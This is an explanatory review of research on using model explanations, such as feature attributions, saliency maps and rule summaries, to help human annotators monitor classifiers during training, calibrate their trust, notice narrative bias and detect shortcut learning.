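# Using Explanations to Let Annotators Monitor and Correct Learning Models

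## What does an annotator see of a learning model, and what can an explanation add?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples for which people, called annotators, have supplied the correct answers, called labels. An annotator might sort emails into folders, mark chest X-rays as healthy or diseased, or judge which of two written replies is better. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree with most of the labels, in the hope that the outputs will also be right for cases nobody has labelled.

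An explanation is a visual or verbal account of why a model made a decision or of what it has learned. For about twenty years, researchers have been attaching explanations to the outputs of learning models so that annotators can follow what a model is learning and correct its mistakes. Researchers still disagree about whether explanations help annotators oversee the model better or only make them feel better informed.

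### What the annotator sees

In ordinary labelling, the annotator sees a case and picks from a set of possible labels. The model is trained later, usually by someone else. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, describe a routine in which a data scientist sees poor results, asks the subject experts for more labels, and trains the model again. The experts may never interact with the model.

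In active learning, the model chooses which cases to send to the annotator during training. The most common method is uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale (1994) named and tested on news headlines in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. Their procedure starts with a rough classifier that estimates the probability that each unlabelled headline belongs to a given category. The annotator labels the few headlines whose estimates are closest to 0.5. The program then fits a new classifier to all the labels so far, and the next round begins.

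Uncertainty sampling helps most with rare categories. If one text in a thousand belongs to the category, a random sample of 500 will most likely contain none that do. Lewis and Gale tested ten categories, each covering between 0.07% and 0.5% of about 319,000 training headlines, and found that uncertainty sampling reduced the number of labels needed for a given quality by a factor of up to 500. But the program took the labels from the news agency's own keywords instead of asking an annotator, so the experiment measured how few labels the method needs and nothing about the person who has to provide them. Ghai and colleagues complain that most later technical work also assumed that annotators never err.

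Active learning can also save much less labelling. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), a classifier that searches software issue trackers for signs of design compromises that create extra work later did best with 1,700 labelled items, about half of the dataset. Language models now do some of the labelling too, alongside human annotators or in place of them, as the survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) describes.

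With or without active learning, annotators see almost nothing of the model they are training. They cannot see what it would currently answer, why, or what difference their last label made. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, call the user of a standard active learner "oblivious to the model's beliefs and reasons for predictions".

Active learning also distorts what the annotator sees of the model. It keeps selecting cases with predicted probabilities near 0.5, so the work becomes harder as the model improves. Showing the model's answer next to each case (called coactive learning) does not correct the distortion. As Teso and Kersting point out, the model is likely to be wrong on the selected cases, so the annotator sees repeated failures and may think a decent model is bad. It is also hard to know when to stop labeling. Lewis and Gale's procedure runs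 for as long as the annotator is willing to label. A score on test data would help, but Ghai and colleagues note that it does not make clear whether the model will work well in real use.

In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) reviewed 184 papers on interactive visualisation systems for machine learning, all from one conference series over ten years. Of the 36 systems that supported labelling, 22 displayed neither the true label nor the predicted one directly, although some of these charted how right and wrong predictions were distributed. Only about eight papers used active learning. Xing and colleagues recommend always showing the current prediction and its confidence. They also list how much to show as an unsolved problem, because seeing a prediction may bias the annotator towards it.

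### Kinds of explanation

A prediction shows the annotator only the model's answer, so an explanation has to supply the reason for it. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that labels a photograph of a husky as a wolf. A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the decision. For an image, the scores are shown as a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture, which here might highlight the snow behind the dog. For a loan application, the scores would attach to salary, age and job.

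An attribution of this sort is a local explanation, because it accounts for one decision. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for instance with the rule "approve if salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24". In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) surveyed 15 studies in which people used explanations to repair text models. They found that local explanations demand a lot of labour, because somebody has to inspect them case by case. A global summary of a complex model tends to be so coarse that it leaves out the less obvious faults.

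An example-based explanation shows the training cases that most influenced the decision. The model may have classified the husky as a wolf because a similar husky in the training set was mislabelled "wolf". A concept-based explanation uses properties that people have names for, such as "pointed ears" or "snow", instead of pixels. Teso and colleagues argue that this is useful because when a saliency map highlights a red sports car, nobody can tell whether the model responded to a car, to a sports car or to the colour red.

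### One attribution worked by hand

For logistic regression, a simple and old kind of model, an attribution takes only arithmetic. The model multiplies each feature's value by a coefficient found in training and adds the products to a fixed base. It then turns the sum s into a probability:

p = eˢ / (1 + eˢ)

A feature's contribution is its value times its coefficient. Ghai and colleagues used such a model to predict whether a person earns more than $80,000 a year. With invented numbers, one case might look like this:

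| Feature | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of education after high school | 3 | +0.30 | +0.9 |
| Weekly working hours above 40 | 10 | +0.04 | +0.4 |
| Unmarried (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 1 | −0.30 | −0.3 |
| Base | | | −1.5 |
| Sum | | | −0.5 |

A sum of −0.5 gives a probability of about 0.38, so the model's answer is "no", even though two of the three features point to "yes". Together the three features add up to +1.0, which would give a probability of 0.73 without the base. The base alone gives a probability of only 0.18, because most people earn less than $80,000. The features raise that to 0.38, which is still below one half. Ghai and colleagues had the same problem in their interface and added a separate bar for the base, since the decision made no sense without it.

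Suppose the annotator objects that marital status should have no bearing on income. Setting that coefficient to zero moves the sum to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the model gives the same answer for a different reason.

Even this exact attribution depends on how the programmer coded marital status, which the annotator never sees. If the programmer had recorded "married" instead of "unmarried", the model would make the same predictions with a base of −1.8 and a coefficient of +0.3 for being married. This person's value would then be 0, so marital status would contribute nothing and its bar would disappear from the chart.

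Deep neural networks do not come apart into such products, and attributions for them are estimates. Gradient methods measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each input. LIME, a widely used alternative, makes altered copies x′ of the case x, with some words or image regions missing, and records the model's output f(x′) for each. It then looks for a simple linear model g that makes the following sum small while using only a handful of non-zero coefficients:

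Σ k(x, x′) · (f(x′) − g(x′))²

The weight k(x, x′) is larger for copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Teso and colleagues warn that this explanation can describe the model's behavior imprecisely because the copies are sampled at random.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task. Snow is a shortcut for "wolf" if most of the wolves in the training set stand in it. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical example in which an X-ray classifier reaches high accuracy through background cues that happen to correlate with the diagnosis. Neither accuracy figures nor labels reveal the problem, because the test scans usually contain the same cues and the labels are correct.

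Ruling out a cue requires someone to decide what evidence should count. A rationale is a person's marking of that evidence, such as an outline around the dog. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the evidence people think is right. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well it matches what drives the model's decision. If snow drives the output "wolf", a saliency map that highlights the snow is faithful but implausible, and it exposes the fault. A map of the same decision that highlights the dog's muzzle is plausible but unfaithful. Most annotators would approve it, so the fault would go uncorrected.

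Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, argue that an explanation should be sound, meaning that everything in it is true of the model, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing important. A list of the ten strongest features from a model with 10,000 features is sound but incomplete. The income chart without its base is also sound but incomplete, and that omission alone makes the decision look like a mistake. Kulesza and colleagues add that an explanation must not overwhelm its reader, which makes completeness harder to achieve.

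Over-reliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, as when an annotator confirms an incorrect "wolf" label because the highlighted region looks sensible. The goal is instead trust calibration, which means trusting a model more when it is good and less when it is poor. By that standard, a good explanation of a weak model should lower the annotator's trust. Ghai and colleagues make this point against studies that count any rise in trust as a success. It is hard for annotators to calibrate their trust because they seldom get outcome feedback, which means being told the correct answer after each judgement. In most labelling work, the annotator's judgement is the only answer available, and the model learns from it.

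### The loop and its three jobs

Explanatory interactive learning is training in which the model shows predictions with explanations and the person may correct both. In Teso and Kersting's version, one round has five steps:

1. Select: the program picks an unlabelled case, typically one on which the current model is unsure.
2. Predict: the model assigns a label.
3. Explain: a local method such as LIME shows which parts of the case led to that label.
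4. Correct: the annotator checks the label and the explanation and changes what is wrong.
5. Retrain: the program fits the model again, with the corrections included.

The rounds continue until the budget runs out or the model is good enough. Pesenti and colleagues describe a batch form, in which the annotator reviews several cases in one debugging session before the model changes.

At the fourth step, the annotator doesn't need to do anything if the label and the explanation are both right. If the label is wrong, Teso and Kersting ask only for the correct one, reasoning that the explanation must be wrong too. This is true of the arithmetic, but the annotator may not be able to identify the error in the explanation. If the person in the income example does earn more than $80,000, each of the three features may still look sensible, and the error may be in the base.

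Ordinary active learning cannot handle predictions that are "right for the wrong reasons", where the label is correct but the explanation is wrong. For example, a model may label a photo "wolf" because of the snow in it. An annotator who can only confirm the label adds another example in which wolves and snow appear together, which may strengthen the model's reliance on snow. If the program shows an explanation, the annotator can mark the snow as irrelevant, and the program converts the mark into further training data. In 28 of the 184 papers that Xing and colleagues reviewed, however, people could study the model but took no reported action to change it.

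An explanation in this loop should let the annotator monitor the model's progress. Teso and Kersting compare this to a teacher who follows a pupil's progress and judges from the pupil's reasons whether the pupil has understood. The explanation should also reveal faults in what the model has learned, especially shortcuts, and help the annotator catch individual wrong decisions before they enter the training data or cause harm in use.

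These jobs require different things of explanations. For monitoring, explanations have to change visibly as the model improves. They can be arbitrarily bad at the start of training, so Teso and Kersting suggest showing them only after some initial rounds. This spares the annotator confusion but also hides the low starting point that would make progress visible. To find a shortcut, the annotator needs faithful explanations and enough cases to see a pattern, and every decision shown may be correct. To catch a wrong decision, the annotator needs an explanation that looks different when the decision is wrong, and has to judge it from a single case, often without being sure of the answer. Checking decisions one at a time will mostly miss the fault in a classifier that identifies wolves by snow, because it will be right about most wolves, while a classifier without this fault will still mislabel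 some huskies. Success at one job is therefore weak evidence of success at another.

### From email folders to active learning

The idea of correcting a model in response to its explanation grew out of research on email. In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) gave 13 students without a computing background printed emails that two algorithms had sorted into folders, with accuracies of 60% and 75%. Each printout carried one of three kinds of explanation: the rule that had applied, the words that counted for and against the folder, or a similar email from the training set. The students found the rules easiest to understand. They also wrote corrections freely, from new weights for words to changes in the algorithm. The study showed that people will give detailed corrections, but because the emails had been sorted before the sessions, it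 did not show whether those corrections improve a model.

In 2010 Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues named the approach in *Explanatory Debugging*. They observed that users of a spam filter can tell it that it made a mistake but not why it was wrong, and they proposed that the program explain its decision and the user point out what is wrong with the explanation. In a first study with nine students, explanations changed how participants thought a program classified passages of text. Nearly all of them initially thought it looked for single keywords. After the explanations, seven understood that it also used the relations between neighbouring passages, though several participants still mistook its probabilities for fixed rules.

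In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues presented EluciDebug, a prototype that looked like an email program. It showed users which words had decided each message's folder and let them raise or lower the weight of any word in response. Compared with people who used a conventional learning system, EluciDebug's users understood the system 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. These results are strong, but the case was favourable because EluciDebug used a naive Bayes classifier, which combines word frequencies in a way that a screen can display almost in full. Kulesza and colleagues left open whether other models would suit the approach.

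Teso and Kersting removed that restriction in 2018. Their method, CAIPI, works with any classifier and any local explanation method, and an active learner chooses the cases instead of the user. However, an annotator who corrects a LIME explanation is correcting an estimate of the model's calculation, whereas EluciDebug displayed the actual calculation.

Ghai and colleagues then studied active learning with human annotators, whom earlier research had mostly simulated. In their explainable active learning, the model shows its prediction with a feature attribution, and the annotator confirms or rejects the prediction. They used crowd workers to compare this with plain active learning and with showing the prediction without an explanation. The workers could also rate and criticise the explanations, but the model retrained only on their labels.

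More recent work addresses the effort that corrections require. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian and colleagues (2026) study models that classify networks of linked nodes. An expert would otherwise have to mark the relevant nodes in every network by hand, so they set a fixed limit on the marking and choose the cases where the model's explanations, as well as its predictions, are most uncertain.

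## Can explanations show an annotator how much a model has learned?

Anyone who labels data has to decide when to stop. Stopping too early leaves a poor model, and stopping too late wastes time on labels that no longer change it. Under active learning, the late labels also tend to take the most work. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of methods for training wildlife classifiers, notes that an ecologist can confirm a clear call from the target species in seconds. An ambiguous call, the kind that active learning often selects, may need long analysis.

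### How projects decide to stop

The usual rules for deciding when to stop labelling do not use explanations. *From Selection to Generation* describes a rule that stops labelling when the model's score on a validation set (labelled cases kept out of training) improves by less than a fixed amount. Other rules stop it when the model's predictions or uncertainty estimates stabilize. A validation set uses labels that could have been used for training. Checking whether predictions have stabilized requires no extra labels, but predictions can stabilize while they are still wrong.

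In practice, people most often stop annotating when the budget runs out. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing and collected details of 33 recent active learning projects with human annotators. Of these projects, 39% ended when the budget ran out, 30% ended based on a test on held-out labels, 12% ended after a fixed number of rounds or items, and 12% used an algorithmic rule. Only one project ended based on a person's assessment of the model. The biodiversity review reports that most studies in its field also run to a fixed budget, and few state a stopping rule.

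Annotators can also track a model's learning by how often they have to correct it. Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, trained a model to analyse the grammar of household inventories from medieval Marseille. In each of nine rounds, the current model annotated 200 sentences, an expert corrected them, and the corrected sentences went into training the next model. The share of words that the expert had to correct fell from 54% to a plateau of 14–18%, while the model's accuracy at naming parts of speech rose from 80% to 98%. Pizzorno suggests stopping when the correction rate levels off, which annotators can see without a separate test set.

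This works because Pizzorno drew each batch without regard to the model, so the correction rate described the inventories as a whole. Under uncertainty sampling, the rate would describe only the hard cases and could stay flat or even rise as the model improved. Ghai and colleagues therefore looked to explanations as another way to see the model's progress.

### The income experiment

Ghai and colleagues recruited crowd workers to judge whether a person earns more than $80,000 a year, using profiles from a census survey. The workers first did 20 practice cases with the correct answers revealed, and they could consult a table of how often people with each characteristic earn that much. Ghai and colleagues analysed 36 people, 12 in each of three conditions:

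- In the labels-only condition, participants saw a profile and gave a label.
- In the prediction condition, they also saw the model's answer and judged whether it was right.
- In the explanation condition, they saw the answer with a bar chart of the five features that had contributed most, plus the bar for the base.

The program selected cases by uncertainty sampling and retrained the logistic regression after every label. Each participant labelled 20 cases for an early model and 20 for a late one, in random order. The early model started from two labelled cases and an accuracy of 50–55%. To make the late model, the researchers automatically supplied the true labels for 200 further queries. A simulation had shown that accuracy levels off at about that point, so the late model needed little further labelling.

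The table gives the model's accuracy on separate test data after the 20 labels. It also gives the share of queried cases on which the participant's label matched the model's prediction, and the share the participant labelled correctly.

| Stage | Condition | Model accuracy | Agreement with model | Participant accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Labels only | 67.0% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Early | Prediction | 64.2% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
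| Early | Explanation | 64.0% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| Late | Labels only | 80.4% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Late | Prediction | 80.8% | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| Late | Explanation | 80.3% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Explanations made no significant difference to how well the model learned. In the early stage, 20 labels raised its accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points in every condition. In the late stage, 20 labels changed it by at most 0.2 points. The late-stage result is weak evidence about the quality of the labels, because adding 20 answers to about 200 true labels cannot change such a model much.

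The table also shows how uncertainty sampling hides progress. Between the early and the late model, accuracy on test data rose by more than 13 points in every condition, but participants agreed with the late model slightly less often. The late queries were so hard that participants got little more than half of them right. Someone who judged the model by how often they agreed with it would have concluded that it had not improved.

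### Trust in the early and the late model

After each stage, participants rated eight statements about whether they would trust the model in use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among participants who saw explanations, average trust rose from 2.42 for the early model to 2.99 for the late one. This change differed significantly from the change in the labels-only condition (p = 0.03). Showing the prediction alone had no such effect. Participants with explanations trusted the early model less than the other groups did, so part of the benefit was lower trust in a bad model.

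This is the best direct evidence that explanations can help an annotator follow a model's learning. Agreement with the model fell slightly in the explanation condition too, so the extra trust cannot have come from agreement, and something in the charts must have looked better to the annotators.

*It seems smart but it acts stupid* offers similar evidence. In this 2023 experiment, people estimated prison terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from a model of either high or low accuracy. Human-like explanations raised trust in the accurate model but had no overall effect on trust. However, each participant saw only one level of accuracy, and nobody was training the model.

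The income result is less secure than you would infer from its p-value, because Ghai and colleagues tested many combinations of condition, stage and personal characteristics on 36 people, and several of the effects they report have p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. They also found that people with no knowledge of AI had very high trust in the labels-only condition and more moderate trust with explanations. About 31% of the sample (11 people) reported no such knowledge, so there were only around four of them in each condition.

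It is also unclear how much trust the late model deserved. Its trust score of 2.99 is near the middle of the scale. The model was right about 80% of the time, but most people earn less than $80,000, so a program that always answered "no" would also do fairly well. The experiment shows that trust moved in the right direction between two very different models, but not that either level of trust was correct or that participants could have told a model with 75% accuracy from one with 80%.

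More importantly, no participant saw a model progress from the early stage to the late one. Ghai and colleagues told them that they were teaching two configurations of a system with different initial performance and learning capabilities. The late model had learned from the true labels, whereas a real annotator's model would also learn from that annotator's mistakes. Participants also didn't have to decide when to stop teaching. Ghai and colleagues suggest that explanations could make people more confident in that decision. This is plausible, but a confident annotator could still stop at the wrong time.

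### Who benefited, and who followed the model into error

Compared with seeing only the prediction, explanations made participants who had done well in the practice cases label more accurately and those who had done badly label less accurately (p = 0.03 for the difference between the two effects). Ghai and colleagues had expected explanations to help people with little knowledge of the task most. These less knowledgeable participants also agreed with the model more often when it was wrong. Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that seeing the model's judgement shifts the person's own judgement towards it.

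Anchoring is a problem for training because an annotator who accepts a wrong prediction adds that error to the training data. It also makes agreement an even worse measure of progress, since agreement rises when annotators defer to the model. In the income experiment, anchoring did not measurably harm the final model, though 20 labels per stage may have been too few for much harm to occur.

A much larger study of labelling, *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024), found that the effect depends on the kind of explanation. In it, 1,200 crowd workers were asked to tell apart three species of wild bee. Each worker labelled ten photographs alone, ten with help from an image classifier, and ten more alone. When the classifier was wrong, people who saw only its prediction agreed with it 47% of the time. With concept-based explanations, which marked properties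 of the bee as relevant or irrelevant, the figure was 45–48%. With example-based explanations, which showed three similar training photographs, it rose to 63% or 69%, depending on how the photographs were selected.

None of the explanations made people noticeably more accurate than the prediction alone, and people did no better in the last ten photographs than in the first ten. So an annotator who knows too little to resist the model's influence can't count on learning enough from the explanations. Because the classifier in this study never changed, the results are evidence about anchoring but don't show whether people could have noticed a model improving. Many more studies address whether explanations increase over-reliance in general.

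Ghai and colleagues propose two ways to reduce anchoring. The annotator could give a label before seeing the explanation, or the program could show a partial explanation that does not reveal the prediction. Some evidence counts against relying on the second. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators marked social media posts as sponsored or not with the help of ChatGPT's explanations, which included reasoning and highlighted words but not the predicted label. The annotators' answers still shifted towards the model's predictions, presumably because the reasons revealed them.

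### Effort, ratings and comments

In the income experiment, explaining every case with a chart increased the reported workload compared with plain labelling, but only among people with some knowledge of AI. Ghai and colleagues suspect that these people examined the charts more carefully. Explanations also lowered satisfaction among participants who scored low on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person likes effortful thinking. Annotators who dislike the charts may stop reading them, which would make the charts useless for monitoring.

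Participants looked at the explanations closely enough to tell good from bad to some extent. In both stages, they rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of wrong ones. When they rejected a prediction, they tended to rate its explanation higher if the prediction was correct, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). There was no such difference among the predictions they accepted, so the ratings did not help identify mistakes that an annotator had just approved.

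The written comments show what people noticed. Participants in the explanation condition left 258 comments on 480 cases, of which 142 contained usable feedback:

| What the comment was about | Number |
|---|---|
| Raising or lowering a feature's weight | 81 |
| Removing a feature, adding one or reversing its direction | 28 |
| Ranking or comparing several features | 12 |
| How features combine | 10 |
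| The logic that leads from the features to the answer | 6 |
| Changes in the explanation over time | 5 |

Most people commented on one feature at a time, saying, for instance, that the model put "too much weight" on being married. Some repeated the same complaint over several cases until they were satisfied with the weight. Participants who saw only predictions wrote mostly about a person's occupation, which was often not the model's most important feature. The charts drew attention to more of what the model had learned.

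Only five comments concerned how the model changed over time. One participant, who had seen the late model before the earlier one, correctly remarked that the system's reasoning had become worse. Another complained that the weights jumped back and forth for the same job. A chart for a single case shows what the model does now, so to notice a change, the annotator has to remember how the chart looked ten cases earlier. Ghai and colleagues suggest displaying the changes from one version of the model to the next so that the annotator doesn't have to rely on memory.

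### What people make of a changed explanation

Annotators can follow a model's progress through its explanations only if they interpret changes in them correctly. Wang and Yin (2023) tested this in *Watch Out for Updates*, using three experiments in which people made decisions with a model's advice. Participants made 15 decisions, heard that the model was being updated, and made 15 more. For every decision, the model's explanation highlighted the two features that had contributed most.

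Within each experiment, all participants received the same predictions, both before and after the update. Only the new explanations differed between groups. In one group they highlighted the same features as the old model's explanations would have, in another about half of the features changed, and in the third almost all of them did. Any difference in trust between the groups therefore could not be due to the model's accuracy.

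The first experiment, with 361 people, used the task of deciding whether a mushroom was poisonous, a subject most participants knew little about. People noticed when the explanations changed, but on average their trust did not depend on the size of the change. The other two experiments, with 394 and 412 people, used the task of predicting whether a borrower would default on a loan. In one, the old model's explanations used features that people consider irrelevant, such as the month in which the borrower first opened a credit account, and the larger the change, the more sensible the new explanations became. In the other, the old model's explanations used income and credit scores, and the new explanations moved towards irrelevant features.

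Here, participants' trust rose and fell with the plausibility of the explanations. Among those who had understood the old model best, stated trust rose by about half a standard deviation when the explanations changed almost completely to sensible features, and fell by as much when they changed almost completely to irrelevant ones, compared with no change. Across all participants, the effects were about half as large or less, and the uncertainty intervals just included zero. None of the experiments found that changed explanations reliably affected how often people's final answers matched the model's.

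These results suggest a less favourable reading of the income experiment. A logistic regression trained on two cases has nearly arbitrary weights, and after 200 more labels the weights will mostly look sensible. Accuracy and plausibility rose together, so participants could have responded to plausibility alone and still appeared to calibrate their trust. Relying on plausibility would be good enough as long as the two keep rising together, but it would mislead an annotator if the model became more accurate by finding a real pattern that looked odd, or if its explanations became more plausible while its predictions did not improve.

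Wang and Yin also found in all three experiments that the more participants thought the explanations had changed, the more accurate they believed the new model to be. This analysis covered only participants who had answered all three questions about the old model correctly. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect any update to be an improvement, as with a new version of a product. Announcing the update may have encouraged this belief, and an annotator whose model retrains after each label gets no such announcement. Still, explanations change most when a model has few labels and is least stable, so an annotator who takes change as a sign of progress could mistake instability for learning.

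Even simple explanations were hard to learn from. The first 15 decisions repeated three patterns, each with two features. Afterwards, only 98 of the 361 people in the mushroom experiment could say what the model would predict for all three. The proportions in the loan experiments were similar. An annotator who lacks a clear idea of the old model will find it hard to notice how the new one differs.

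### Confident mistakes that nobody queries

Annotators can misjudge a model because of which explanations they see, as well as how they read them. In active learning, uncertainty sampling skips every case on which the model is confident, including those it gets wrong. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, point out that the annotator then forms an impression of the model from cases that leave out these mistakes, a distortion they call narrative bias.

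In a follow-up from the same year, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, define it as the average loss on the queried cases minus the true expected loss:

(1/T) · Σ Lₜ(xₜ) − R

Here xₜ is the case queried in round t, Lₜ(xₜ) is the loss of that round's model on that case, T is the number of rounds, and R is the final model's expected loss over all cases. If a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, average losses are error rates. The result is negative when the queries make the model look better than it is and positive when they make it look worse.

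Suppose there are 1,000 cases, and 100 of them belong to a group that the model always gets wrong with high confidence. It gets 95% of the other 900 right, or 855 cases. The program never queries the group of 100. If the queries represent the remaining 900 fairly, the annotator sees an error rate of 5%, while the true rate is 14.5%. The narrative bias is 0.05 − 0.145 = −0.095. Further labelling makes the impression more misleading. Once the model gets 99% of the 900 right, the annotator sees an error rate of 1%, but the true rate is still 10.9%.

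Real uncertainty sampling would pick the harder cases among the 900. If the model were wrong on 40% of those, the bias would be 0.40 − 0.145 = +0.255, and the model would look much worse than it is. Both distortions can occur at once. An annotator who knows that the queries are unusually hard, and allows generously for that, still won't know that the group of 100 exists. Explanations do not help, because the program only explains the cases it queries. A stopping rule that waits for predictions to settle would also miss the group, because the model's answers for it never change.

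Popordanoska and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial data. They scattered 941 blue points over a plane and placed 100 red points in 25 small clusters among them. A classifier first trained on five labelled points identified only a few of the red clusters. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting points around the edges of those clusters and left most of the others undiscovered. In the follow-up, this was still true after 140 queries.

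It is less clear how common the problem is outside such constructed data. Popordanoska and colleagues measured narrative bias on 15 real datasets using the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are correct. On 12 of the 15, uncertainty sampling made the model look worse than it was. It made the model look better than it was on all 15 only after the researchers flipped the labels of some clusters of cases and gave errors on them 25 times the normal weight. On ordinary data, then, an annotator who judges by the queried cases is more likely to underrate the model than to overrate it. Overrating is rarer but more dangerous, because it leads people to deploy a bad model.

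### Letting the annotator choose the cases

Popordanoska and colleagues propose explanatory guided learning as a remedy. The program shows a global explanation of the current model, and the annotator, rather than the program, chooses the next training case, preferably one that the model gets wrong. The program then retrains the model with that case and produces a new explanation. In the follow-up, the explanation is a list of rules, usually between 5 and 30. One rule from a hepatitis dataset predicts that patients will die if they are aged between 38.5 and 48.5 and their level of alkaline phosphatase, a liver enzyme, is above 73. A doctor can judge such a rule without looking at individual patients, and can supply a counterexample if it is wrong.

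To obtain the rules, the program looks for a simple model g that imitates the full model h. It makes the following sum as small as possible:

M(h, g) + λ · Ω(g)

M measures how far the two models' answers differ on average, Ω measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much weight simplicity gets. A large λ gives the annotator a short list that is easy to read but less faithful.

Popordanoska and colleagues prove that if the rules never misstate more than a fraction ρ of a model's decisions, an ideal teacher who corrects the rules until nothing is wrong with them will produce a model that errs on at most a fraction 2ρ of cases. If ρ is 5%, the model could still err on 10% of cases, which is as large as the hidden group in the example above. In the experiments, the rules matched the model with an F1 score that was usually above 0.8, so they could have misstated many of its decisions.

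*Are Good Explainers Secretly Human-in-the-Loop Active Learners?* (2023) argues that choosing training data with the help of explanations is itself active learning, in which a person is part of the selection rule. Researchers can therefore compare it with automatic selection. When Popordanoska and colleagues did so on the artificial red and blue points, guided choice had an average F1 score of 0.70, against 0.52 for uncertainty sampling and 0.47 for asking for examples of each class in turn without showing what the model had learned. Guided choice had no general advantage on the 15 real datasets, where it scored higher than uncertainty sampling on seven, lower on seven and the same on one. After the researchers planted hidden groups in the data, it scored higher on seven, lower on five and the same on three.

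All the annotators in these experiments were simulated by a program that knew the true labels. The program picked the rule with the worst score about 90% of the time and returned a case that the rule's model got wrong. Less attentive versions, which often picked a different rule, did nearly as well. But a real person has to recognise a mistake without being told the answer. This may be especially hard in the hidden groups, where the model is most confident and its rules may be most persuasive.

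The results on narrative bias are weaker still. By the F1 measure, guided choice removed the overestimate on 13 of the 15 datasets with planted groups. This follows almost automatically from the design, because the simulated annotator keeps choosing examples the model gets wrong for as long as it can find any, which makes the model look bad. Popordanoska and colleagues accept that a low value here only means the rules are useful for finding mistakes. A person who saw only mistakes might trust a good model too little, and the experiments did not collect anyone's estimate of the model's accuracy.

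A random sample is hard to beat for that estimate. If the annotator labelled 200 of the 1,000 cases in the example at random, about 29 of the model's answers would be wrong, and about 20 of those would come from the hidden group. Popordanoska and colleagues object that held-out data does not convey the same information as a global explanation, and a score alone would indeed not show where the model fails. But the annotator could look through the 29 errors and would probably notice that most of them were alike. If the hidden group had 5 cases instead of 100, the sample would contain only one of them, and an expert might be more likely to find the group by noticing a rule that looked wrong.

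Annotators also have to read more with global explanations than with local ones. Popordanoska and colleagues therefore suggest mixing the two. The program would select most of the cases and show the rules occasionally, at the annotator's request, or once new labels make little difference to the model. They have not tested this scheme. An ordinary stopping rule would end the labelling once new labels make little difference, so showing the rules then would let the annotator see the whole model just before deciding whether it is finished.

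## Can people tell from explanations that a model has learned the wrong thing?

A model can stop improving, pass its tests and still depend on a shortcut. People hope explanations will reveal such shortcuts largely because of a few audits in which researchers found that an accurate model relied on something absurd.

### The copyright tag and the X-ray marker

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers that both recognised horses well in a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The title of their paper, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.

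They drew saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the model's output score and distributes it backwards through the layers until it reaches the pixels. At each layer, it divides the relevance Rⱼ of a unit j among the units i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) · Rⱼ

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. These shares sum to the unit's relevance at every step, so the pixels' scores add up to the output.

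One classifier was a deep neural network, and its maps highlighted the horse and rider. The other used an older technique called Fisher vectors, and for some photographs its maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag.

Getting from such a map to a claim about the model takes several steps:

1. The reviewer notices that a map highlights something the task should not require. At this point the tag is only a suspect.
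2. The reviewer checks whether the highlight recurs in other images with the same prediction.
3. The reviewer looks for a link between the cue and the label in the data. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, and it was distinctive of horses. Nobody had noticed this before.
4. The reviewer changes the cue and leaves the rest of the image alone. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" decision and hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".
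5. The reviewer decides that the cue has nothing to do with the task.

The fourth step proves that the model depends on the tag. This step does not use the map, which only helped in choosing where to cut.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, took a similar approach with chest X-rays. They trained models the way several published systems had been trained, on 408 COVID-19 images from publications and websites and 112,120 images without COVID-19 from one American hospital. On X-rays from Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance, but this drop did not show what was wrong with them.

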